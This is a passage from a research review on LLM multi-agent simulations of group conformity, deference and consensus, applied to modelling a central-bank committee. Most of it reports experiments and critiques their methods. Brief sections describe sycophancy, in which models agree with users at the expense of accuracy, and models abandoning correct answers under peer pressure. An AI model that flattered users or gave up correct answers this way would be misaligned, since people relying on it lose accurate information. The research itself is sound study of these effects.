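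Li and colleagues then looked for where the agents failed. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups chose correctly only 3.7% of the time. When the program automatically added everything each agent knew to its first message, this rose to 92.6%, so the agents could evidently combine the facts once they had them. Instructing agents to share everything worked less well, raising accuracy on the three original tasks to 46.7%. Warning them that others might have different information raised it to 36.7%. Weaker groups tended to agree on a popular option before the important facts came up, while agents in the best groups noticed when another agent said something new and asked for more.

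This resembles the difference between seeing votes and seeing clues in cascade theory, except that here the agents are free to reveal their clues and often do not. Giving agents private information would therefore not be enough to make a simulated committee realistic. If a researcher gave each regional president a separate survey and the committee ignored most of them, the cause could be herding or the agents' failure to mention the surveys. The transcript would help distinguish these cases, because it records whether each survey was shared with the other members before they voted.

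Li and colleagues largely solved the problem for the agents by organising the discussion better. Each agent shared one or two relevant facts in each of two rounds and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. This raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups on the 18 tasks from 3.7% to 80%, a clear improvement for a team of agents that has to find the right answer. But the human groups were 38.5% accurate after discussion on the three tasks they tried, so a simulated committee that followed this procedure would probably pool its members' knowledge better than the committee it represents.

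## Conformity to a majority

In the herding experiments, participants had private clues or tastes that the group could override, but conformity can also occur without any private information. In the best-known conformity experiments, the participant sees the same lines as everyone else in the room, and the right answer is obvious, but all the others give a wrong one.

### Asch's line experiments

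Solomon Asch published the first of these experiments in 1951, and Deutsch and Gerard later adapted it. According to EBSCO, eight men matched lines on eighteen pairs of cards, but seven of them were actors working for Asch. On most trials, the actors all gave the same wrong answer before the real participant spoke. About a third of the participants' answers on these trials matched the majority's, according to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*. About three quarters of the participants conformed at least once.

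Asch also had one actor give the correct answer while the others stayed wrong. Conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5%, although nearly everyone still contradicted the participant. The main change was that he was no longer alone, so a sharp drop of this kind is a useful sign of normative influence.

Human conformity rises quickly with the size of the majority and levels off at three or four people. It is stronger when the lines are harder to tell apart. Private answers weaken it, though it is unclear by how much. Simply Psychology attributes most of the yielding to a wish not to stand out, but in Deutsch and Gerard's version, partitions lowered the error rate only from about 30% to 25%. Students who fully grasped that they were anonymous might have yielded less.

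### Putting the group in a prompt

With a language model, the actors become lines of text. The design in *LLMs Trust Their Own* is among the closest to Asch's. The researchers first ask a model a multiple-choice question on its own. If it answers correctly, they ask again in a new conversation and list the answers of seven earlier participants, who all chose the same wrong option. In one question, a student proposes that plants gain mass in proportion to the light they receive, and the model must say what kind of statement this is. The correct answer is "a hypothesis", but all seven participants have chosen "a theory". The researchers then calculate

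> conformity rate = answers that switch to the majority's wrong option ÷ all answers to questions the model got right alone

Only one model runs in such a test, so no cascade can develop as it did in the Music Lab experiment.

Models also change their answers when there is no majority to follow. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small open models the messages of six simulated peers. When all six peers said they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers. When three peers gave the right answer and three gave wrong answers, the models changed 34.9%. The formula above counts only switches to the majority's option, so it leaves out some of these changes.

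None of the studies in this section tested people on the same questions as the models. Their comparisons with people rely on published results from other tasks, so similar patterns of conformity are more informative than similar rates of conformity.

### Larger majorities and single allies

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, twelve open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters conformed on 13.3% of trials on average, well below the 32% in Asch's experiments with people. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the rate to 6.7%.

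Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, examined how conformity grows with the size of the group. They asked twelve models that can read images to choose between two lines, two colours or two boxes of dots, and used only images that a model judged correctly with no peers present. They then showed the model up to ten wrong answers from other participants and measured the probability that it would choose the wrong option. In most models this probability kept rising as the group grew, in some cases almost to 100%. It levelled off at three or four peers, as it does in people, in only a few of the larger models.

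A single ally affects people very differently from most of the models in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. The table shows how the conformity rate changes as more of the seven peers answer correctly.

| Correct answers among the seven peers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Asch) | 32% | 5.5% | – | – | – |
| Two models of 3–4 billion parameters | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
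| Six models of 7–14 billion | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| Four models of 27 billion or more | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The small and medium models mostly stayed with the wrong answer until it was close to losing its majority. They seemed to respond more to the vote count than to having an ally. The large models responded to the first ally, but only slightly.

Bellina and colleagues found a stronger response to allies. Conformity in a 32-billion-parameter model fell markedly when a fifth of the peers answered correctly, and almost disappeared when half did. Two details help reconcile the two results. A model of that size belongs with the large ones in the table, whose conformity fell by about 40% with two allies out of seven. With only two options, an evenly split group favours neither, so a model that merely counted votes would also stop conforming.

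A dissenter can reduce conformity even by giving a wrong answer. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added one participant who gave a wrong answer that differed from everyone else's. This clearly reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, the two models most prone to it, and worked equally well for factual questions and matters of opinion. In people, by contrast, a 1969 experiment by Vernon Allen and John Levine found that a dissenter reduces conformity on facts but has less effect on opinions. This difference matters for simulated committees because their members often disagree about priorities as well as facts.

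### Difficulty, confidence and plausible answers

Models resemble people most closely in how they respond to difficulty. Across 57 school and university subjects, Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 3 conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity. Bellina and colleagues controlled difficulty directly by making the two colours in their images more alike, and found a correlation of 0.97 between difficulty and conformity. Both results are consistent with informational influence.

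Zhu and colleagues found that models conformed less on questions where they had initially been more confident, but Bellina and colleagues found no consistent effect of confidence once they took difficulty into account. Bellina and colleagues may have missed an effect because they kept only images on which the model was already almost certain, so confidence varied little.

All these models are small or medium-sized by current standards. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* covers six recent ones, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the missing word of a sentence 100 times. It then chose between two words, both alone and after other participants had all chosen the word it had written less often. When ten participants chose a word that the model had sometimes written, the model chose that word 49 percentage points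 more often, on average, than when it answered alone. The increase was 30 points for a word the model had never written but that meant nearly the same as its most frequent answer, and zero for a word with a clearly different meaning.

These models therefore lack the behaviour that made Asch's experiment famous, agreeing with a plainly wrong answer. They do show something like the human plateau, since conformity grew between one and five peers but hardly changed between five and ten. The researchers did not test three or four peers, so conformity could start to level off there, as it does in people.

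The recent models conformed most when both answers were plausible, and a committee deciding whether to hold or raise an interest rate normally faces that kind of choice. Their resistance to majorities that gave absurd answers is therefore weak evidence that they would resist a majority in a simulated rate decision.

### Right and wrong majorities

Following a majority is useful when the majority is right. Qu and colleagues used 2,500 questions to test whether peers correct a model's errors as often as they cause new ones. In their baseline, three of the six peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers in the baseline and 62.9% when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers in the baseline and 51.5% when all six peers were right. Unanimous peers therefore raised the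 rate of abandoned correct answers by 47 percentage points, but the rate of corrected errors by only 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

Part of this gap comes from the baseline, which already favours the right answer by three votes to one. A unanimous wrong group reverses that majority, while a unanimous right group only strengthens it. The questions also differ, since a model tends to make its initial errors on harder ones, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge.

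A fairer comparison uses only the questions that the models first got wrong. When peers agreed on another wrong answer, models switched to it 56.8% of the time, compared with 51.5% when peers agreed on the right answer. So models seem to follow agreement at similar rates whether or not it is correct. Models also differed widely. With unanimous peers, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones, while Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% and corrected 5.0%. The choice of model could therefore determine how readily a simulated committee appears to conform.

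### The PIMMUR audit

A more basic objection is that such experiments do not simulate a group at all. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reviews 576 simulations of social behaviour from 350 papers and assesses them against six principles, whose initials spell PIMMUR. The table shows the share of studies that met each principle, excluding those that reported too little to judge.

| Principle | Requirement | All studies | 34 studies of conformity and peer influence |
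|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% | 76.5% |
| Interaction | One agent's output affects other agents | 92.6% | 97.1% |
| Memory | Agents retain information between rounds | 83.5% | 58.1% |
| Minimal-Control | The prompt does not steer agents towards the behaviour under study | 46.7% | 59.4% |
| Unawareness | Models cannot work out what the experiment is testing | 37.7% | 15.6% |
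| Realism | Researchers compare the results with evidence about people | 36.1% | 17.6% |

*Profile* guards against agreement that arises only because the agents are identical copies. *Interaction* excludes designs in which the researcher writes the peers' answers into the prompt. *Memory* requires agents to carry what they have heard into later rounds, so a single-round test fails.

*Minimal-Control* allows researchers to describe a situation in a prompt but not to request the result. In one simulation of fake news, agents were told to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. When the auditors removed that instruction, the share of agents who ended up believing the news fell from 56% to 33%.

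The auditors tested *Unawareness* by showing each study's instructions to six recent models. A study failed if at least three models could identify the phenomenon and how it was supposed to work. *Realism* requires evidence from people, because agreement with a theoretical model shows only that two models agree.

In the audit, 91.1% of the studies failed at least one principle, and only 14 met all six. The audit does not show how common scripted peers are, because it included only simulations with interacting agents. Most Asch-style tests were therefore probably excluded, which would explain why conformity studies did so well on Interaction. The 15.6% for Unawareness is the most damaging figure for conformity research, because Asch's experiment is in many textbooks and a model that recognises it may produce the result they describe.

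### Rerunning the herd effect

The auditors also repeated a conformity experiment from *Herd Behavior* (2025) by Young-Min Cho, Sharath Chandra Guntuku and Lyle Ungar. In the original design, an agent answers a multiple-choice question, reads how many other agents chose each option, and may then revise its answer. The auditors used GPT-4o-mini and 2,152 questions, most about everyday social situations and the rest about difficult science.

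In the auditors' version, the agent has a four-turn discussion with other agents that are instructed to favour a particular answer. It must infer their opinions from the discussion, rather than being given a count. The auditors report that the agent switched to the group's answer significantly less often than in the original design, and in some configurations not at all. They conclude that the original effect was probably an artefact of the method.

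The size of the reduction is uncertain. The auditors report an odds ratio of 1.54, which would mean, for example, a fall from 50% of answers to 39%. But the statistical formula in their methods section has no term for the difference between the two designs, so it is unclear how they obtained this number.

The new design also changed several things at once. It introduced live discussion, concealed the purpose of the test and made the majority harder to detect, and an agent can't conform to a majority it doesn't notice. The auditors introduced their principles separately in another rerun, about friendships and rivalries among three agents. Adding interaction alone made almost no difference, which suggests that live discussion may not have been the important change in the herd experiment either.

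A lower rate also does not show that the new version reflects human behavior more faithfully, because the auditors did not put the same questions to human groups. Asch's participants heard each scripted answer spoken aloud, so they did not have to infer anything. A show of hands before a committee's final vote provides much the same information as the count in the original experiment.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* defends scripted peers on similar grounds. A language model receives everything as text, so it cannot tell a scripted answer from the same answer given by a live agent, and a script lets the researcher control exactly what the model reads. This is a good defence when a study measures how an agent reacts to a given set of votes, but it does not extend to a whole meeting, where the agent's reply would change what its colleagues say next.

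The possibility that models recognize the experiment is harder to dismiss. If a model has learned the textbook result and reproduces it, its conformity should rise with the size of the group and fall sharply when an ally appears. The weak response to a single ally in *LLMs Trust Their Own* is therefore unlikely to be an imitation of Asch's results. Findings that match the textbook, such as greater conformity in public, could more easily be imitation. A model that recognizes the experiment could also resist the majority, which might be one reason the recent models never followed the far-fetched words.

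### Can a model feel pressure to fit in?

Two studies test for normative influence by varying who will see the answer. Bellina and colleagues told each model either that other participants would see its response or that the response would stay private, using 100 matched pairs of sentences to reduce the effect of any one wording. Most models conformed significantly more in public, as people do.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto et al., 2026) used a question with no right answer, so that the peers' opinions would carry little information. A meeting of twenty must decide whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gives the model a preference for one fruit and says that several colleagues prefer the other. Four of the six models conformed more often when the ballot was named than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot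 but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in the model's performance review, or that the model would keep working with the same colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B did not respond to any of these changes.

The results in the public and private conditions match a human pattern, but there are two reasons for caution. Bito and colleagues tried only a few wordings, and although they ran each prompt 120 times, they mostly used settings that make a model give nearly the same answer every time, so the repetitions add little evidence. A performance review also introduces a new audience, because an employee may vote with colleagues to satisfy whoever writes the review, without caring what the colleagues think.

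Bito and colleagues also compared one model's internal activity when the prompt mentioned a named ballot and when it said that the peers knew more about the room. The two prompts shifted activity in different directions in the network's earlier layers, which they think suggests that normative and informational conformity may have separate mechanisms. But any two sentences with different meanings could produce different activity. A stronger test would check whether several descriptions of social pressure produce activity that is more similar to one another's than to the activity produced by descriptions of better-informed peers.

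*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that conformity in these simulated groups is not yet a social norm, because other members' behaviour has to maintain a norm. The colleagues in the fruit experiment are a few words in a prompt and cannot reward or punish anyone. The paper proposes putting models in a real multi-agent setting where others can reward or punish them, then comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions.

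Two points count against the simpler explanation that chat models conform because developers have trained them to please. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when that makes its answer less accurate, probably comes in part from training on human ratings, since people often prefer replies that agree with them. But the other members of a simulated group are not the user, and, as *LLMs Trust Their Own* points out, the model was not rewarded in training for their approval. Zhu and colleagues also found that base models conformed more than the versions tuned to follow instructions, which is the opposite of what we would expect if training to please were the main cause.

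Sycophancy could still contribute, because the peers' answers usually arrive inside the user's message, and a model may treat them as a hint about what the user believes. A researcher could test this by having the user express a view that contradicts the group. A sycophantic model should side with the user, while a model that responds mainly to the group should be less likely to adopt the user's view.

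Some conformity may be a response to repeated text rather than to social influence. Zhu and colleagues replaced a list of identical answers with one sentence saying that all the previous participants had chosen that answer. This gave the model the same information about the majority, but it conformed less. In Hu and Qu's experiment, an unattributed line repeated six times overturned more correct answers than six named speakers did, which also suggests that repetition has an effect of its own.

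These explanations imply different results when a committee switches to secret ballots. Agents that respond to descriptions of an audience should become more independent, as people probably would. Agents that respond to repetition should vote much as before if the prompt still lists everyone's earlier views. A researcher simulating this reform would therefore first need to find out which kind of agent the committee contains.

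## Deference to chairs, experts and one's own group

Counting how many members hold a view leaves out who they are. Deference means giving a view more weight because of who holds it. In a simple formula, that weight is the exponent w:

> new odds = old odds × (strength of the argument)ʷ

Suppose a committee member thinks that raising the rate and holding it are equally likely to be right, and then reads an argument that favours a raise by 2 to 1. If she gives its author a weight of 1, her odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If the author is the chair and she gives him a weight of 2, her odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. With a weight of 0, she ignores the argument. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) similarly describe debates between agents as Bayesian updating with weights that depend on identity.

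### Changing only the label

A researcher can measure this weight with a relabelling test, showing an agent the same message in two separate conversations and changing only the speaker's label. If the agent's answers differ by more than their usual random variation, the label must have caused the difference.

The test does not show whether the agent was wrong to treat the two speakers differently. If the chair's past recommendations were right 80% of the time and the newest member's 60%, a recommendation given without reasons deserves more weight when it comes from the chair. For this reason, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts deference as a bias only when an authority sways a decision further than its evidence would justify. But a label can also indicate rank or membership of the listener's own group, neither of which is necessarily related to accuracy. A researcher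 could separate expertise from rank by stating each speaker's record and giving the better record sometimes to the chair and sometimes to the newest member. If the agent follows the chair in both cases, it is deferring to rank.

*EAIR* (2026), a study of teams of business agents, ran a relabelling test of 480 trials in which an agent reviewed an identically worded incorrect conclusion. The reporter was a vice president of engineering who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance rating, a senior lawyer, an engineering intern or an agent with no title. Reviewers could open records containing the evidence. They opened 140 records when the report came from the vice president and between 178 and 182 for each of the other reporters. Most of the difference was in the one record that would have settled the question. Outcomes depended on whether reviewers had seen the evidence, and the vice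 president's title affected outcomes by making reviewers less likely to look at it.

A real member who trusts the chair may not read the staff analysis. Many simulated committees could not show this kind of deference, because their agents receive all the evidence in the prompt.

The vice president's label implies both power over the reviewer and knowledge of engineering, so the main experiment does not show which mattered. A supplementary study in *EAIR* varies title and power separately. A simulated central bank would need to do the same, since its chair is usually both powerful and well informed. *Belief in Authority* (2026) compared several kinds of authority among agents that discuss and evaluate answers. Roles based on expertise or being admired had more influence than roles based on formal office, even when the researchers controlled what the agents said.

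In the same experiments, the discussion drifted towards the agents in authority roles because they kept their positions while the others were more flexible, not because the ordinary agents actively fell in line. This complicates the relabelling test, because telling an agent that it is the chair may make it less likely to change its position. The committee may then end up agreeing with the chair even if nobody gives the chair's view extra weight. To measure deference alone, the researcher has to change the label only in the listeners' prompts.

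Choi and colleagues instead remove the labels, so that an agent can't tell its own earlier answer from a peer's and has to weigh them equally. They found that agents gave in to their peers far more often than they stuck to their own answers. Equal weights are sensible for agents solving a maths problem, but they would be a poor model of the FOMC, whose chair clearly has more influence than other members, although economists disagree about how much.

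### The chair in the FOMC's transcripts

Researchers cannot rerun an FOMC meeting with the chair's words attributed to another member, so the evidence on human chairs comes mainly from records of what members said they wanted and what the committee then did. Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea (2005), in *Committee Decisions on Monetary Policy*, used such records to work out each member's preferred policy under two chairs, Arthur Burns in the 1970s and Alan Greenspan from 1987 to 1996. They estimated that Burns's preference had a weight of about 40% to 50% in the committee's decisions, compared with about 8% for each member if all twelve had equal influence.

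Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2026), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, studied a longer period, covering 268 meetings between 1966 and 1990. At least two research assistants classified each transcript, and the researchers made the final classifications. This gave them 3,008 cases in which a participant's preferred rate change was clear. They then estimated the passthrough, which is how much the committee's decision changed, on average, with a participant's preference. The first column of figures below treats participants as individuals, and the second uses the average preference of everyone in the same role.

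| Role | Passthrough, individuals | Passthrough, role averages |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Governors and the New York Fed president | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Other Reserve Bank presidents with a vote | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Reserve Bank presidents without a vote | 0.34 | 0.50 |

When the chair wanted a rate 50 basis points higher, the decision was on average about 41 points higher, compared with 21 points for a single governor. Howes and colleagues conclude that the committee largely follows its chair.

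These figures reflect more than influence. Presidents without a vote have a passthrough of 0.34, and much of this probably reflects news that moved everyone in the same direction. If inflation jumps, a non-voting president wants a higher rate and the committee raises it, whether or not anyone listened to him. The comparison with individual members also overstates the chair's lead, which is smaller in the second column because averaging cancels out some of the individual quirks. The chair is still ahead in both columns, but the chair's estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range from roughly 0.4 to 1.2.

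A more basic problem is that a chair may recommend what the committee will accept. In *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair*, Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2020) argue that the chair's proposal always passes "because it is designed to pass". In their model, the chair makes the first proposal and the median member may get to make a counter-proposal.

For example, suppose that the rate is 5.00%, the median member wants 5.50% and the chair wants 6.25%. If the median member can only accept the proposal or keep the current rate, she will accept anything up to 6.00%, which is as far above her ideal as the current rate is below it. The chair therefore proposes 6.00%. If she might be able to make a counter-proposal, she can hold out for a rate closer to 5.50%, and the chair might have to propose 5.75%. The transcript would record that the chair recommended 5.75% and the committee adopted it. Anyone who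 took this recommendation for the chair's true preference would conclude that he had complete control, although he wanted a rate half a percentage point higher.

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia fitted this model to economic data and rate decisions from 1974 to 2008, without using members' stated preferences. Under every chair from Burns to Ben Bernanke, a version with some chance of a counter-proposal fitted better than one in which the chair dictated the rate. Their earlier study, *Monetary Policy by Committee* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2010), compared four voting models at five central banks, including the Federal Reserve. A consensus model, in which a change needs a supermajority, fitted best at all five. In the other three models, the chair dictated the decision, the chair controlled the agenda, or a simple majority decided.

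Gary Richardson, a former official historian of the Federal Reserve, similarly suggests that in the weeks and months before a meeting, chairs gauge members' views and adjust their own position to seek a consensus (KSMU, 2026).

The transcripts may thus overstate the chair's power, but the models that find limits to it rest on strong assumptions. In the 2020 model, members differ only in how much they dislike inflation above or below its ideal level, so the most hawkish member is always the most hawkish and the gaps between members never change. Real members' positions are less stable. The safest conclusion is that the chair has far more influence than anyone else but can't move far from the middle of the committee. In Kazinnik and Sinclair's program, the captured chair also failed when its proposals moved too far from the other members' views, though the program's rules largely guaranteed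 this.

Apart from deferring to expertise, members may follow the chair to protect their influence in future meetings. Howes and colleagues found that passthrough was about a third lower for members who had dissented at least once in the previous four meetings. They suggest this could be a punishment for dissent, but note that members may also dissent when they already expect to lose the argument in future meetings. If dissent does reduce influence, a simulation that resets before every meeting leaves out part of the pressure to go along, because its agents have no future influence to lose.

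### Influence earned by being right

Some of the deference on the FOMC appears to follow recent performance instead of rank. In *Policy by Committee*, Laarits, Matthies and colleagues (2026) studied 365 meetings from 1976 to 2019. They compared members' forecasts of inflation, unemployment and growth with the data that arrived before the next meeting, and measured how closely the committee's next decision matched each member's preferences. When a member's forecasts fitted the new data one standard deviation better, the member's alignment with the decision was 0.10 to 0.18 standard deviations higher, and their influence on the discussion was 0.05 to 0.14 standard deviations higher.

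These effects are small, and part of the alignment could arise without deference. If inflation is unexpectedly high, the member who forecast it turns out to be right, but every other member also has a reason to want a higher rate. The committee will then move towards her position even if nobody remembers her forecast. The measure of influence is less open to this objection because it records what a member contributed to the decision during the meeting.

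Laarits and colleagues found that 82% of members' arguments cited public information. Scores for how far each member's arguments favoured higher or lower rates hardly changed when the researchers excluded arguments that cited private sources. Most disagreement came from different beliefs about how the economy works. One member may think low unemployment quickly raises inflation, while another thinks the link is weak. The first will forecast higher inflation than the second when jobs are plentiful and lower inflation when they are scarce, so neither is consistently more hawkish.

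Real committee members also argue mostly from shared facts, which partly answers Holm-Hadulla's objection that simulated members all share the same facts. But this raises a different problem for simulations with one-sentence personas. Describing an agent only as a "hawk" doesn't give it a theory of the economy that can turn out right or wrong, so the other agents have no basis for trusting it more after a good forecast. A simulation could provide that basis by giving each agent specific beliefs about the economy and showing everyone how each member's last forecasts turned out. The researcher could then run a relabelling test by swapping the agents' forecasting records and leaving their arguments unchanged.

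### Electing a leader with and without names

Deference can also affect whom a group chooses to lead it. In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) had 748 people elect leaders in groups of four during Lost at Sea, a survival exercise. Half the members of each group were men. After a discussion, everyone rated their own willingness to lead from 0 to 10. The two with the highest ratings became candidates, and the group voted by ranking them. The winner's score on a final task affected everyone's bonus. All members also did this task alone, so the researchers knew who would have been the best leader.

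In 88 groups, members saw one another's names, avatars and pronouns. In the other 99, they saw only animal names such as "Bear" or "Cat". The groups with real identities elected a man 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the groups with animal names, although men did not do significantly better on the task.

The researchers also measured how far the elected leader's score fell short of the best member's, and divided this loss into two parts:

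> total loss = loss when the best member was not a candidate + loss when the best member was a candidate but lost

With names visible, the total was 14.5%, with 5.0 points from the first part and 9.5 from the second. With animal names, the total was 10.7%, with 6.5 points from the first part and 4.2 from the second. Hiding names therefore seems to have helped voters choose between the candidates, but it did not lead more of the best members to stand.

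Qian and colleagues then built matching groups of agents from four model families. Each agent received one participant's demographic profile and survey answers and read that person's group discussion. The agents rated their willingness to lead and voted, but they did not talk to one another, because in early trials their conversations had developed differently from the human ones. In a third condition, the agents read the discussions from the animal-name groups without a profile. The table shows how often each kind of group elected a man.

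| Groups | Names visible | Animal names | Animal names, no profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 55% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50% | 59% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 57% | 73% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58% | 55% | 51% |

Qian and colleagues describe Gemini and GPT as mirrors that reproduce human bias, and Claude as a mask that hides it. Gemma fitted neither description and behaved much the same whatever it was shown. The description of Gemini is fairly well supported. With names visible, it elected nearly as many men as people did, and its losses from poor choices had a similar pattern. It also chose the same leader as the human group 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice among four members. Beating 25% is weak evidence, though, because agents that nominated the same two candidates as the people and then picked one at random would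 match them half the time. GPT-4.1 mini also matched the human choice more often than chance, but it elected equal numbers of men and others, so it did not reproduce the bias in the overall results.

The evidence that Claude chose better leaders is weaker than it looks. Its groups lost only 2.0% with names visible, but the researchers calculated this from the agents' own scores on the task, which varied so little that almost any choice of leader would have been close to the best. In 82 of the 88 Claude groups, at least one man and one other member tied for the best score, compared with 32 of the 88 human groups.

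With animal names, all four models elected men more than half the time, but only Claude's 73% is clearly different from an even split. Much of this skew arose before the vote. The agents still had profiles that included their own gender, and those playing men gave themselves higher ratings. Both candidates were men in 25 of the 99 Claude groups, and neither was in only two. The man won in 47 of the remaining 72. When the agents had no profiles, the skew almost disappeared. Qian and colleagues suggest that Claude may correct for bias when names are visible and may respond to signs of confidence in the men's writing when they are not. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly.

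A company using agents to screen job applicants would want them to ignore gender when it is unrelated to ability, because that is fairer. But a researcher who wants to know whether hiding names would help a real committee needs agents that share people's gender bias. When names were hidden, the share of male leaders fell by 10 percentage points in the human groups but rose by 16 points in the Claude groups and 9 in the GPT groups. A researcher relying on either model would have concluded that hiding names puts women at a disadvantage. In the Gemini and Gemma groups, the share fell by only 3 or 4 points. The human result is uncertain too, since with this number of groups the change could be due to chance.

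The groups with animal names had different members and different discussions, so this was not a strict relabelling test. With agents, a researcher could reuse one discussion and swap only the names and pronouns. *AgentReview* (2024), an early simulation of academic peer review with language-model agents, had already examined the effect of hiding identities. Qian and colleagues cite it as evidence that hiding them can make decisions fairer. Their own results suggest that the effect depends on the model and may differ from the effect on people.

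### Trusting one's own group

*LLMs Trust Their Own* comes closer to a pure relabelling test. Twelve open models answered questions after seeing seven peers agree on a wrong answer. The researchers then changed the prompt only by adding a group label beside each peer's answer and a sentence that assigned the model to a group.

They used three kinds of group. In the first, the model was in Group Blue and others were in Group Green, with no explanation of what the colours meant. In the second, the labels were "AI assistant" and "human participant". In the third, peers belonged either to the model's own family, such as Llama, or to GPT. The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer. The human figures come from a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues.

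| Groups | Own group wrong | No labels | Other group wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Abrams) | 58% | 32% | 8% |
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 13.3% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 13.3% | 6.9% |

Models, like people, followed their own group more than the other one. But people followed their own group more and the other group less by about the same amount, whereas models mainly gave less weight to the other group. The meaningless colours produced the largest gap. None of these labels gave the model any reason to think one group knew more about the questions, so the differences are hard to justify as deference to expertise.

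Human majorities were a partial exception, because models followed them almost as often as unlabelled ones. The researchers suggest that training may teach models to take human views seriously. Their simpler explanation is that a model may already assume that unlabelled participants in a study are people.

Labels also changed the effect of an ally who gave the correct answer. When six members of the model's own group were wrong and the ally came from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%, compared with 16.7% when all seven members of its own group were wrong. When six outsiders were wrong and the ally came from the model's own group, conformity fell from 7.6% to 5.2%. An ally from the same group as the majority made little difference in either case. The rise to 21.4% is striking because a correct answer had replaced one of the wrong ones. A single different label may make the division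 between the groups more noticeable and lead the model to give the outsider's answer less weight.

Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects. Conformity was then 8.1% with the model's own group, 6.7% without labels and 5.6% with the other group. Neither labelled rate differed statistically significantly from the unlabelled rate.

The researchers also replaced the group labels with a credential. Models adopted their peers' wrong answer 19.6% of the time when the prompt described the peers as safety-aligned, and 6.2% of the time when it described them as not safety-aligned. This resembles deference to experts, but being safety-aligned does not make anyone better at comparing lines or answering science questions, and the models had no way to check the claim. They still favoured peers who shared their own status.

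In the Takano simulation, each agent has a stance and sees its peers' stances beside their votes, so "hawk" and "dove" could act as group labels, much like "Blue" and "Green". A dove may then discount a good argument for raising rates because it comes from a hawk. Real committee members may do this too, but researchers can't tell from the transcripts how often, because hawks and doves seldom make the same argument. With agents, a researcher could present the same argument for a raise once as a hawk's and once as a dove's, and compare how far the other members move. The argument might reasonably persuade them more when it comes from a dove, since it goes against the speaker's known leaning. Agents playing hawks should give it that extra weight about as readily as agents playing doves. If only the doves do, they are probably favouring their own group.

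## How often simulated and human groups reach consensus

Conformity and deference act on one member at a time. Their combined effect appears in how many groups end a discussion in full consensus, with every member giving the same answer. Of the 100 human groups that Shao replayed with agents, between 24% and 57% reached full consensus, depending on how one treats members who stayed silent or never submitted a second answer.

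### Who counts as a member

Suppose four people each answer a puzzle and then discuss it in an online chat. Three settle on the same new answer. The fourth, Omar, never types a word, and the only answer on record for him is his first one, which differs from theirs. Shao compares four ways of scoring such groups.

| Rule | Whose answers count | Omar's group | Groups scored | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
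| Carry-forward | Every member's last recorded answer, however old | No consensus | 100 | 24.0% |
| Submitted answers | Only answers that members actually submitted | Consensus, unless Omar resubmits his old answer | 98 | 52.0% |
| Active members | Only members who posted at least once | Consensus | 100 | 57.0% |
| Fully active groups | Every member, but only in groups where all of them posted | Left out | 45 | 51.1% |

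Like Omar's, 55 of the 100 groups had at least one silent member. Some of these people may have been absent rather than quiet. Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2021) collected the discussions, 500 in all, for *DeliData*. They recruited most participants on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and let up to two extra people join each chat in case others left or stopped responding. They count 1,579 participants, 20% fewer than the 1,974 Shao counts in the same 500 groups. About 20% of Shao's participants never posted, so Karadzhov and colleagues probably left these people out.

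If someone has left the chat, the carry-forward rule records a disagreement that never took place. But a quiet member of a real committee still votes, so leaving out quiet members would overstate how often that committee agrees.

### The card puzzle

The groups were solving the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, S, 6 and 7. The groups had to decide which cards they needed to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

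The correct answer is A and 7, though many people choose A and 6. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, as would a vowel behind the 7. Turning over the 6 is pointless, because the rule doesn't say what must be behind an even number.

Each participant first answered alone, and only 11% were right. The group then chatted for a few minutes, and each person answered again. Participants earned $2 for taking part and another dollar for a correct answer. They earned nothing for agreeing, and the instructions allowed them to keep their first answer. A jury has to agree or report that it can't, so it might reach consensus more often than these groups did.

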